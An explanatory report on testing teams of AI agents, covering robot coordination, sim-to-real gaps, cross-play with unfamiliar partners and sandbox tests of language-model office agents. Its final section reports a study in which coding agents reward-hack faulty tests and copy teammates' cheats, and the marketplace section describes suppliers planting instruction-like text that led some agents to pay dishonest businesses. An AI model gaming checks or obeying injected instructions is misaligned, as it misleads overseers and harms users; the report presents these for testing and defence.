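A small example shows why this is dangerous. Two warehouse carts, A and B, approach a crossing at 1 metre per second, and the nearer one is supposed to go first. A is 2.0 metres away and B is 1.9 metres away, so A should wait. Each cart knows its own position but depends on messages for the other's. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) defines the age of information as the delay between its generation and its arrival. For a decision, one has to add the time that has passed since it arrived. Suppose B has just heard from A, while A has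 missed a message and is using an older one:

| | Own distance | Other cart's distance, from the message | Age of the message when used | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 2.0 m | 2.2 m | 0.3 s | Go |
| Cart B | 1.9 m | 2.02 m | 0.02 s | Go |

Both carts go, although each applied the rule correctly to the information it had. If d is a cart's distance from the crossing, v the speed and τ the age of A's information, A wrongly goes whenever B's lead is too small to show up in the old message:

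d_A − d_B < v · τ

Here the lead is 0.1 metres and v · τ is 0.3 metres. B's fresher information doesn't help, because B is right to go.

Messages can get this old even when the equipment works. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) measured delays of only 10 to 20 milliseconds between their one-tenth-scale cars. But the cars communicated five times a second, so the latest message would have been about 0.21 seconds old just before the next one arrived. If one message were lost, that age would rise to about 0.41 seconds.

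Timestamps help if the carts' clocks are synchronised. A can then calculate that B's message is 0.3 seconds old, estimate that B has since moved 0.3 metres, and wait. But if B's clock runs 0.25 seconds ahead, A calculates an age of only 0.05 seconds, estimates that B is at 2.15 metres, and goes. The carts could instead go only when they detect a clear lead of 0.3 metres, but in this case neither would detect one, and both would wait until another rule broke the tie.

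*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a robot boat that collects floating waste. It warns that timing errors between software modules can look like controller faults, and advises careful attention to synchronised clocks and message timestamps.

One remedy is to make the agents act together. In Liu and colleagues' system, each vehicle reports that it is ready, and a coordinator then tells them all to move. The two vehicles finished their tasks at the same step, whereas with the three other methods they finished about 6 to 12 steps apart on average. There were no collisions in 40 trials, though the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is still about 7%. These results cannot be attributed to synchronisation alone, because the method also corrects each vehicle's movements. A full step forward was 20 centimetres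 in simulation, but with domain randomisation alone the real vehicle covered only 13. After five steps it would be about 35 centimetres short, perhaps still in a gateway that should have been clear for its partner. Synchronisation also takes extra time, and a coordinator that crashes could halt the whole team.

Another remedy is to train with realistic delays. Smith and colleagues did this and added a safety shield, a program that changes unsafe commands before they reach the motors. On a miniature three-lane road with two obstacles, their cars had no collisions, compared with two for a similar method that ignored delay, three for their own method without the shield, and five for domain randomisation. These counts are small, and the laboratory network was unusually good. Smith and colleagues say delays in production vehicle networks are 50 to 200 milliseconds, so they trained with longer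 delays than they measured in the laboratory. Success on the testbed still doesn't show that the cars would cope with a slower production network.

### From the simulator to the laboratory

The Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab in Germany has 1:18-scale cars and a road network with a large intersection, a highway loop and several ramps. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the lab to measure the reality gap in two steps, first from a simple simulator to a digital twin (a more detailed simulation based on records from the real cars) and then from the twin to the cars themselves. They ran the same policies in all three settings with no further training in between, which is what "zero-shot" means here.

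In each environment, the researchers ran three separately trained policies three times from each of three sets of starting positions, for a total of 27 runs per environment. Each run had three cars and lasted 18 seconds. The researchers copied the starting positions measured in the laboratory into both simulations so that the simulated and laboratory runs would be comparable.

| Average over 27 runs | Simple simulator | Digital twin | Physical laboratory |
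|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Metres driven outside the lane per 100 m | 46.0 | 38.8 | 41.1 |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

At these speeds, the cars covered about 1,100 metres in each environment, so the collision rates correspond to roughly 4, 24 and 48 collisions.

Not all of this twelvefold increase is due to the reality gap. In the simple simulator, the policy steered the cars directly, while in the digital twin and the laboratory it planned a path for a separate controller to follow. That controller smoothed the driving, which is why the cars kept to their lanes better in the laboratory than in the simple simulator. Comparing the digital twin with the laboratory is fairer because both used the same controller. Collisions still roughly doubled between the two, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the number of collisions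 varied greatly from run to run.

Two conditions also made the test easier. Beerwerth and colleagues used three cars after early trials with more, such as five, led to frequent collisions. The laboratory also gave the planner synchronized, up-to-date positions for all the cars, which largely avoided the problem of the two carts. However, the policies had trained only on the intersection and had to drive on the whole map, which made the task harder in all three environments.

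Poor transfer by one agent can worsen another agent's performance. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, raced pairs of small drones. One policy had learned by racing an opponent, with rewards mainly for getting ahead, and another had learned alone, with rewards for progress towards the next gate. The gap between simulated and real average speed was 0.43 metres per second for the policy that had learned by racing and 0.76 for the one that had learned alone. These results apply only partly to cooperative teams because racing is competitive, but the drones do have to share airspace.

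The more worrying result came from races against a third policy that had transferred badly. The race-trained drone beat it in 66% of 50 simulated races but crashed in all three real ones, twice while clearly ahead. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the crashes to the opponent's unexpected behaviour. Three races are too few to estimate a win rate, but the mechanism is expected in a Markov game, where each agent's policy is part of the other's environment. An agent that transfers well still has to cope with agents that transferred badly, much as it would with an unfamiliar partner.

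### When success is checked

A simulated action often succeeds instantly, while a real device takes time. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in smart homes in *SimVerity*, using single agents and fixed plans, not teams. They gave the same commands to simulated and real lights and used a camera to see what the real ones did. They relied on the camera only after confirming that it could distinguish "on" from "off", and they treated trials without a reliable observation as missing evidence, not as agreement.

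Their main measure is the false clearance risk, the probability that something fails on the real device given that it passed in simulation:

FCR = P(fails on the device | passes in simulation)

The simulator passed all 240 light trials, but the camera showed that in 42 of them (17.5%) the light had not yet carried out its command when the check took place. In 20 trials, the software's report of the light's state was also wrong at that moment. There were no failures once the lights had settled, so the false clearance risk in the same trials was either 17.5% or zero, depending on the timing of the check. Timing also affects results within simulation. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier smart-home benchmark in which waiting three seconds before the check raised one agent's success rate from 44% to 62%.

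A half-second delay hardly matters when a lamp is switched off, but it can matter in a team, where another agent may act on the result at once. If one robot reports that it has stopped and a second robot immediately drives past it, a stop that takes effect half a second later is a failure. Developers should therefore check the result at the moment the next agent will rely on it, even if the final state always ends up right.

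A second simulator could not replace the camera because its verdict matched the first simulator's whenever both could give one, so it caught none of their shared errors. Zhan and colleagues had more success predicting failures from earlier physical trials. Their forecasts beat a simple baseline in all eleven later sessions, although a lookup table of each device's past delays beat the forecasts in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. At two other sites, they found no false clearances in the reported or settled states, since the relays there report a change only after the device confirms it, so a failure rate from one building may not apply to another.

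### The checkpoint for leaving simulation

Developers need some physical trials before deciding whether a team of agents is ready for a full programme on the testbed. These trials can be short and slow, with people standing by. For each one, they should copy the starting positions and team size into the simulator and compare the two results run by run. Comparing average success rates is not enough, because a team could succeed in 90% of both simulated and physical runs but fail in different ones.

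A few dozen pairs of simulated and physical runs cannot establish a low failure rate, since even 27 physical runs without a failure leave an upper bound of about 10%. The pairs do give developers a measured starting point for the safety factor. For collisions in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab, the factor would be about 2 for the digital twin and 12 for the simple simulator. If the physical runs produce a kind of failure that the simulator cannot represent, the team should return to simulation.

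The log should show how old each message was when an agent used it, including the worst cases, and how long each action took. The average network delay is not enough, because it would have looked fine in the example of the two carts. The developers can then put the measured times into the simulator and repeat the earlier tests. If the final network will be slower than the laboratory network, they can delay messages artificially on the testbed.

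Developers should also repeat the most important fault tests on the hardware, for example by switching off a radio, halting one robot or setting a clock wrong by a quarter of a second. It is best to write down the simulator's predictions beforehand. If the robots stop safely when the simulator predicted that they would carry on, they have passed the safety test, but the simulator has failed to predict their behaviour.

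Finally, the testbed needs a way to stop the agents that does not depend on them. The safety shield that Smith and colleagues built triggers an emergency stop if it finds no safe action, but it runs on the same onboard computer as the policy and relies on positions that other cars report. A frozen computer or a wrong message could disable both the shield and the policy. For ground robots, a separate circuit could cut motor power whenever the supervisor's regular signal stops, so that a network failure would also stop the robots. Drones would need a different design, since cutting their power makes them fall. Testers should trigger the stop with the whole team moving at full speed, because a robot that stops safely when alone may be hit by the one behind it.

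## Agents that must work with unfamiliar partners

In most of the tests described so far, agents worked with teammates that had trained with them or ran the same policy. In real use, an agent may also have to work with a person, another company's agent or, during an update, an older version of itself. Agents can do almost perfectly when tested with the partners they trained with (self-play) but terribly when tested with partners trained separately (cross-play), because agents that learn together tend to develop private conventions.

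Suppose one company's warehouse carts learn that the cart coming from the north goes first at a crossing, while another company's carts learn that the cart from the south does. Either rule works within one company. But if a north-first cart comes from the north and meets a south-first cart from the south, both go. If they approach from the opposite sides, both wait. Neither company could find the problem by testing only its own carts.

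### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they score nothing.

Two agents that learn together soon settle on one of the nine better levers, say lever 4, and score 1 every time. Another pair has no reason to settle on lever 4. If each pair ends up on a random lever among the nine, a player from one pair matches a player from the other only one time in nine:

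| Choice | Score in self-play | Expected score with a stranger who chooses the same way |
|---|---|---|
| A random one of the nine levers | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| The 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is the worst choice in self-play but by far the best with a stranger, because it is the only lever that two strangers can both single out. A checkpoint that selected agents by their self-play score would reject an agent that chose this lever.

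Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, finds this lever by changing what the agent maximises:

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

J is the pair's expected score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards of the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine equal levers but cannot move the 0.9 lever, because its reward is different. An agent that pulls lever 4 therefore trains with a partner that might pull any of the nine, and averages 0.11. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets 0.9 under every relabelling. However, with an unfamiliar partner, this choice works only if the partner also pulls the 0.9 lever. An ordinary self-play agent never does, so an Other-Play agent paired with one would score nothing.

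### Reading a cross-play table

A cross-play table has a row and a column for every agent, and each cell holds the result for one pairing. The diagonal holds the self-play results. In this invented example, robots from four companies meet at a narrow doorway, and each cell gives the percentage of runs in which both get through safely:

| Arrives first ↓ / second → | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
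| A | 99 | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| B | 97 | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| C | 98 | 97 | 99 | 61 |
| D | 96 | 98 | 97 | 99 |

The usual summary compares the average of the diagonal, here 99%, with the average of all the other cells, here 94%. This five-point gap obscures a much larger problem in one pairing. When a robot from C arrives before one from D, 39% of runs fail. The reverse order works well, so a table that averaged the two orders would show a failure rate of only 21%. At a site that used only robots from C and D, the overall average of 94% would be irrelevant. Evaluators should weight the pairings by how often they will occur and examine the worst one separately.

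An average can also make a method look worse than it is. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around a few values instead of spreading evenly. In one case, three of eight training runs produced noticeably weaker agents. If every agent plays every other, those three are in 18 of the 28 pairs.

### Evidence from Hanabi and Overcooked

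Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They use a limited number of hints to identify colours or numbers, and try to play the cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed, and had each pair play 10,000 games.

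| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show which agents could work with an unfamiliar partner. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

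Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Such cross-play is easy to run and worth doing, but here it poorly predicted how the agent would do with people.

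Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had found a similar problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one of three agents. One agent had trained in self-play, another with a population of other agents, and the third with a model of human play built from about eight recorded games per kitchen. The third agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two in the rest.

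In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved as if everyone would walk around in the same direction, and it kept bumping into people until they gave way. People learned to work around these habits, so the team's score rose even though the agent had not improved.

People also communicate in ways that tests among AI agents may never exercise. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compares how often cards played in the game Hanabi failed with how often they should have failed if players knew only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected for pairs of people and 16.4 points less often for people playing with AI agents, but 0.6 points more often for pairs of rule-based agents. This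 gap does not measure skill, and the rule-based agents mostly played cards they knew to be safe. The human pairs also came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players may rely less on conventions. People's results also varied widely with their AI partner. On cards that looked about equally risky, they failed 14.4% of the time with one partner and 34.4% with another.

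Because tests with people are slow and expensive, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used more than 100,000 two-player games to train bots that imitate people. An Other-Play agent averaged 13.91 points with these bots, but its median was 19. A game scores zero if the players run out of lives, so they probably did well in many games and ran out of lives in a sizeable minority. Reviewers at a checkpoint should ask for the share of games lost this way, which neither the mean nor the median gives.

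### Language-model agents

Language models might be expected to share conventions because they have all learned from human text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the team a total of 5, or she can signal without losing points by switching a lamp on or off. If Bob is a stranger, the sensible choice is to give up the 5 points and let him see the animal.

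The models often used the lamp instead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose "on" to mean cat, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose it to mean dog, and both called their choice the usual or natural one. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy did not help. GPT-5.2 then paid in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, but the copies did not share a consistent code.

Later models have done much better in harder games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write a program that would play well with unknown partners. The models could test their programs only in self-play. In one Overcooked kitchen where partners have to form a convention during the game, ordinary self-play training produced agents that scored 145 when paired with themselves and −81 when paired with one another. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored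 174 and 172 in the same two pairings. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain all of this, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens and still beat every earlier method the researchers compared.

When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximise self-play scores instead, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. These models were also better at exploiting private conventions, so developers have to make working with unfamiliar partners part of the goal.

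Hayler and colleagues had models choose each move directly or write a program in a single attempt, while Chirra and colleagues let them test and revise their programs, so the later study does not simply replace the earlier one. GPT-5.6 Sol did well when it could revise its program, but in the lamp game it chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The HR, IT and finance agents respond to messages as they arrive, which makes them closer to the agents that choose each move directly. Chirra and colleagues warn against reading their game results as evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world.

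Agents that can talk to each other may still misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave each model in a pair half of a maze map and let the two discuss the route. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row. The error was not obvious at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. Results also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. These models are now old, but *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which tested seven newer models in a word-signalling game, also found weaker coordination between different models than between copies.

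### Three remedies and their limits

Developers can train an agent with many different partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately generated partners with different conventions and tested the resulting agent with 25 people in Overcooked. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent outscored an expert human partner on average. But variety helps only if it includes the differences that matter. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with varied partners. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless. In Hanabi, an agent that Dizdarević and colleagues trained with 144 partners averaged only 14.01 points with the human-like bots. Those partners came from 36 training runs, each saved at four points, so they were less varied than 144 separately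 trained partners would be. Pasumarti and colleagues, however, reported that racing drones showed some ability to handle opponents they had not trained against.

Symmetry-aware training, such as Other-Play, removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. Developers must first list the symmetries, which is easy for the colours in Hanabi but probably impossible for a real setting such as an office. Some private conventions also survive. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and because every colour meant the same thing, shuffling the colours did not break the convention. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a cleaner counterexample in a two-round lever game. Players who match in the first round can both repeat their choice in the second, or both switch. Either policy is optimal under Other-Play, but a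 player who repeats will fail to coordinate with one who switches.

The method also works only if every developer adopts it. If they do, differences in how they program it may matter little. Wolski and colleagues built 11 competent versions of Other-Play for another card game. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version.

Agreed protocols are the most direct remedy. Chirra and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 a written description of conventions that human Hanabi players use. Its programs' score with a bot that follows those conventions rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. But their score with bots that imitate people's actual games fell from 19.34 to 18.17. People mix and adapt their conventions, so a program that follows the written version may not play any better with them.

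Davidson and colleagues argue that nobody can write a protocol for every situation in advance, or force other parties' agents to follow it. Even when every agent follows a protocol, they can misunderstand each other. If the protocol requires a start date but not a date format, an HR agent can send 04/03 for 4 March, and a finance agent can read it as 3 April and schedule the first payment for April.

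Agents can also agree more loosely, on principles instead of messages. Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any convention that they could swap for an equally good one. In the lamp game, the models then consistently chose the safe option. The instruction reduced failures in six of nine games for one model and in five for another. But it also made agents too cautious, and they kept to the safe option even when they had time to work out a convention together. For a payroll system, erring towards caution is usually better.

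### The checkpoint for new partners

Developers should first list the partners that the agents will meet, then keep some of them out of training and tuning. These held-out partners should come from several sources, because testing with only one kind of partner can give a misleading result. In the tests by Chirra and colleagues, one agent trained with an established method scored 19.70 with the human-like bots but only 5.19 with the bot that follows written conventions.

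The tests should also change one thing at a time. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests new teammates and new kitchen layouts separately, so that failures caused by one are not confused with failures caused by the other. To stop developers from tuning their agents to the held-out partner bots, Dizdarević and colleagues keep the bots on their own server and allow each registered entrant a single run of 1,000 games.

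If the agents will work with people, people should take part in the test. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 participants played Hanabi with another person and with two different agents, in varied order so that practice would not favour one partner. Testers should report first encounters separately, because people adapt to their partners. They should also count how often the person had to give way or correct the agent, because a team score can hide this.

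At least one partner should be faulty, for example by responding late, repeating requests, reporting a wrong position or stopping halfway through a job. Even a capable agent may not cope with a poor partner. When GPT-4.1-mini opened the maze conversation vaguely, o3 partly copied its style and no longer tried to establish the whole map. Grok-3-mini, a small model from xAI, did better when a partner wrongly rejected a move. It noticed the confusion, compared maps again and asked for agreement before going on. Agents with a faulty partner can pass even if they do not finish the task, provided that they stop or ask for help without causing harm.

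Finally, every pairing should reach a minimum score in both orders. With a minimum of 90%, the doorway robots would fail because of the pairing of C and D, even though the average across all pairings is 94%. But the lowest score in a large table may be partly bad luck. If twelve pairings each succeed 95% of the time and testers run each one 20 times, the chance that at least one scores 85% or lower is about 61%. Testers should therefore plan in advance to retest the worst pairings with a larger number of runs, and judge them on the new runs alone. If C and D still fail, the site can keep them apart while their developers agree on who goes first. An agent that meets a partner outside the tested list should fall back on a cautious default, such as stopping at the doorway or passing the request to a person.

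## Testing teams of language-model agents in sandboxes

Office agents do most of their work through other programs, so a card game or a maze can test only part of it. The HR, IT and finance agents have to read contracts, open accounts and set up payments, and a mistake in any of these can hurt someone. In a sandbox, they can do the whole job with copies of the real tools. This also exposes faults outside the models, such as a permission that is too broad or an error message that no agent can interpret.

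### What the sandbox contains

Singh and colleagues divide a sandbox into eight components. The onboarding team's sandbox might have these:

| Component | In the onboarding sandbox |
|---|---|
| System under test | The agents, with the models, prompts and permissions they will have in the pilot |
| Environment | Copies of the personnel, account and payroll programs, invented employee records, and simulated managers and new employees |
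| Boundary | A closed network and credentials that work only inside it |
| Inputs and disturbances | Hiring requests, corrected forms, program outages |
| Measurement | Logs of every message, command and changed record |
| Intervention | A stop that does not depend on the agents |
| Evidence record | The logs, together with the software versions and settings |
| Residual risk | Anything the sandbox leaves out, such as a real bank's delays |

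A copied tool should reject bad input just as the original does. Huo and colleagues add that its description should have the same effect on agents as the original's, because agents read descriptions when deciding which tool to use. The employee records should be invented, since copying real ones would put private data into a test system, but they should be as untidy as real ones, with missing fields, people who share a name, and staff who left and came back.

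Another language model usually plays the people the agents deal with. Testers might tell it to act as a manager who knows a new employee's start date but gives it only when asked. If the simulated manager always answers at once and in full, testers can't find out whether the agents ask for missing information or make it up. Using the same model for the manager and the agents is also risky, because both may interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way when a real manager would interpret it differently.

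Each agent should have its own credentials. The log then shows which agent did what, and testers can check whether an HR agent and a finance agent could together pay an employee who does not exist. If all the agents share one account with full rights, testers cannot tell which actions the pilot's permissions would block.

Huo and colleagues call the full log of an agent's run its trajectory, which includes the agent's written reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned. For a team, the log should also include the messages between agents and the state of each record before and after an agent changes it. The agents should not be able to edit these logs, since an agent told to tidy up old files could delete them without intending to hide anything.

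The external stop should cancel every agent's credentials at once and halt the programs that run the agents. Testers should trigger it mid-job and check what is left behind. The stop may leave an employee with an open account but no payroll record, which is a nuisance, but it is a serious failure if the finance agent sends a payment twice after a restart.

### How one mistake reaches the payroll

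Suppose the company hires Maria Santos for three days a week. Her contract gives a full-time salary of $60,000 and a working share of 60%, so she should earn $36,000 a year, or $3,000 a month. A fourth agent checks the finished work.

| Agent | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| HR | The contract | Records a salary of $60,000 and leaves out the 60% |
| IT | The HR record | Opens an account correctly |
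| Finance | The HR record | Sets monthly pay at $5,000 |
| Checker | The HR record and the payroll entry | Confirms that they match |

All four agents report success. Santos gets her account and her pay on time, but she is overpaid by $2,000 every month. This run would pass a test that checks only whether the team finished the onboarding, and it would also pass one that compares the payroll entry with the HR record. The finance agent would also pass if tested alone, like the procurement agent that trusted a misread forecast.

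More checkers will help only if they look at different evidence. If each of k checkers independently catches a mistake with probability c, the mistake gets past all of them with probability

(1 − c)ᵏ

If three checker agents each catch half of all mistakes independently, 12.5% of mistakes get past all three. But if the HR record contains the wrong salary and all three compare the payroll entry with that record, the mistake gets past them every time. Only a checker that opens the employee's contract can catch it. Testers can plant a wrong salary in the HR record in, say, 100 runs and count how often it reaches the payroll. They can then use the log to find which agent caught it in the other runs.

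### Six group failure modes

Reid and colleagues describe six group failure modes, one of which is an error that passes from agent to agent. The examples in this table are their hypothetical cases, except for Santos's salary.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent makes an unexpected mistake and others build on it | Santos's full-time salary reaches the payroll |
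| Communication failure | Two agents understand a message differently | A power-grid agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and a publicity agent tells residents to use power normally |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a blind spot | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce one another's errors | A panel follows one agent's social-media plan and drops better ideas |
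| Deficient theory of mind | Agents overlook what the others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250% and kills the demand |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own targets at the group's expense | A stock agent splits its orders to avoid an approval rule |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can both end in a unanimous wrong answer, but they need different remedies. Testers can tell them apart by asking each agent for an answer before the discussion begins. If the agents are already wrong in the same way, the company should try a different model for at least one of them. If they start with different answers and then agree on a wrong one, collecting their answers separately would help more. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of the second kind, in which agents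 estimating a probability lost a correct minority view after criticising one another's work. In another case it describes, agents worked in sequence and produced a confident estimate because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

### How often teams fail and whether checking helps

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the system. Working with six expert annotators, they identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Examples include repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is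 perfect agreement.

Better verification improved the results, which fits the Santos example. However, the study used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so its failure rates are a poor guide to how a current team will perform, though its list of failure types is probably less outdated.

A company could have one agent coordinate the others and check their work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams discussed the task as equals, and hybrid teams combined these two approaches. The researchers tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

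Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel, and a centralised team raised the average score by 80.8%, from 0.349 to 0.631. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, independent agents lowered the score by 70%, from 0.568 to 0.170. A single agent in this game could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed a separate agent.

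The workplace tasks most closely resemble onboarding, and scores on them differed little. A single agent scored 0.629, a decentralised team 0.664 and a centralised team 0.621. Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is a useful warning, but the evidence for the statistical interaction behind it was only suggestive after they corrected for testing many effects at once.

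The researchers also estimated how much errors multiplied in the text that the agents produced. Relative to a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Task failure rates differed much less, at about 63% for independent teams and 53% for single agents, a ratio of 1.2. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, the error factor had no significant relation to performance.

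Better evidence supports the claim that a coordinator prevents agents from losing information, as the HR agent did with the 60%. The rate of such omissions was 8.3% in centralised teams, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%, but these teams needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent.

The company should therefore run one agent with all the tools through the same sandbox tests. If that agent does as well as the team, it is probably the simpler choice, since there are no messages to misunderstand. But a single agent would need permission both to add employees and to pay them. The company might keep separate agents for that reason alone, much as many companies don't let one person do both jobs.

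### Agents that work for someone else

The IT agent may also have to order a laptop from suppliers that use their own agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some failures arise only between agents with separate owners or private information. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may discover it only if it happens to word its request the right way. Other failures disappear, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, because these agents never had one.

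Microsoft researchers built a sandbox for this kind of trade. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Customer agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked questions, received proposals and paid. The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V · F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order includes everything the customer needs and 0 otherwise. An agent that buys a cheap meal at a restaurant without the required parking has therefore wasted the whole price.

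When the agents received the three best-matching businesses at the start, the better models came close to the highest possible total score. They did worse with ordinary search, and increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered the total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Agents accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, giving it a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones.

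A sandbox where every simulated supplier answers instantly and in the same order would never reveal an IT agent's habit of buying from whichever supplier replies first. Testers should repeat the same purchase with the order of replies changed. If the agent switches supplier, it is responding to speed rather than price or quality. The software around the agent could then withhold payment until several offers have arrived.

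Tests should also include simulated suppliers that sometimes lie. Bansal and colleagues had businesses invent awards and reviews, or add text that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents had no chance to learn from previous purchases, so newer systems may behave differently.

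### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad habits from their teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. One test in each problem was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. Agents had instructions to report any problem they could not solve as specified, and not to write code that merely satisfied the test. Agents that wrote such code anyway were reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing result.

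When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, with each program labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that were not given it. A small change to the instructions can therefore affect cheating more than whether an agent has teammates.

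Cheating spread among the agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record, 34% still cheated. The program may have shown them a method that worked, despite being labeled as rejected. It is still unknown whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, and Vaid suggests testing this.

Warnings worked much better when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted in the record. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. With warnings from honest agents, the share was 12% after three rounds.

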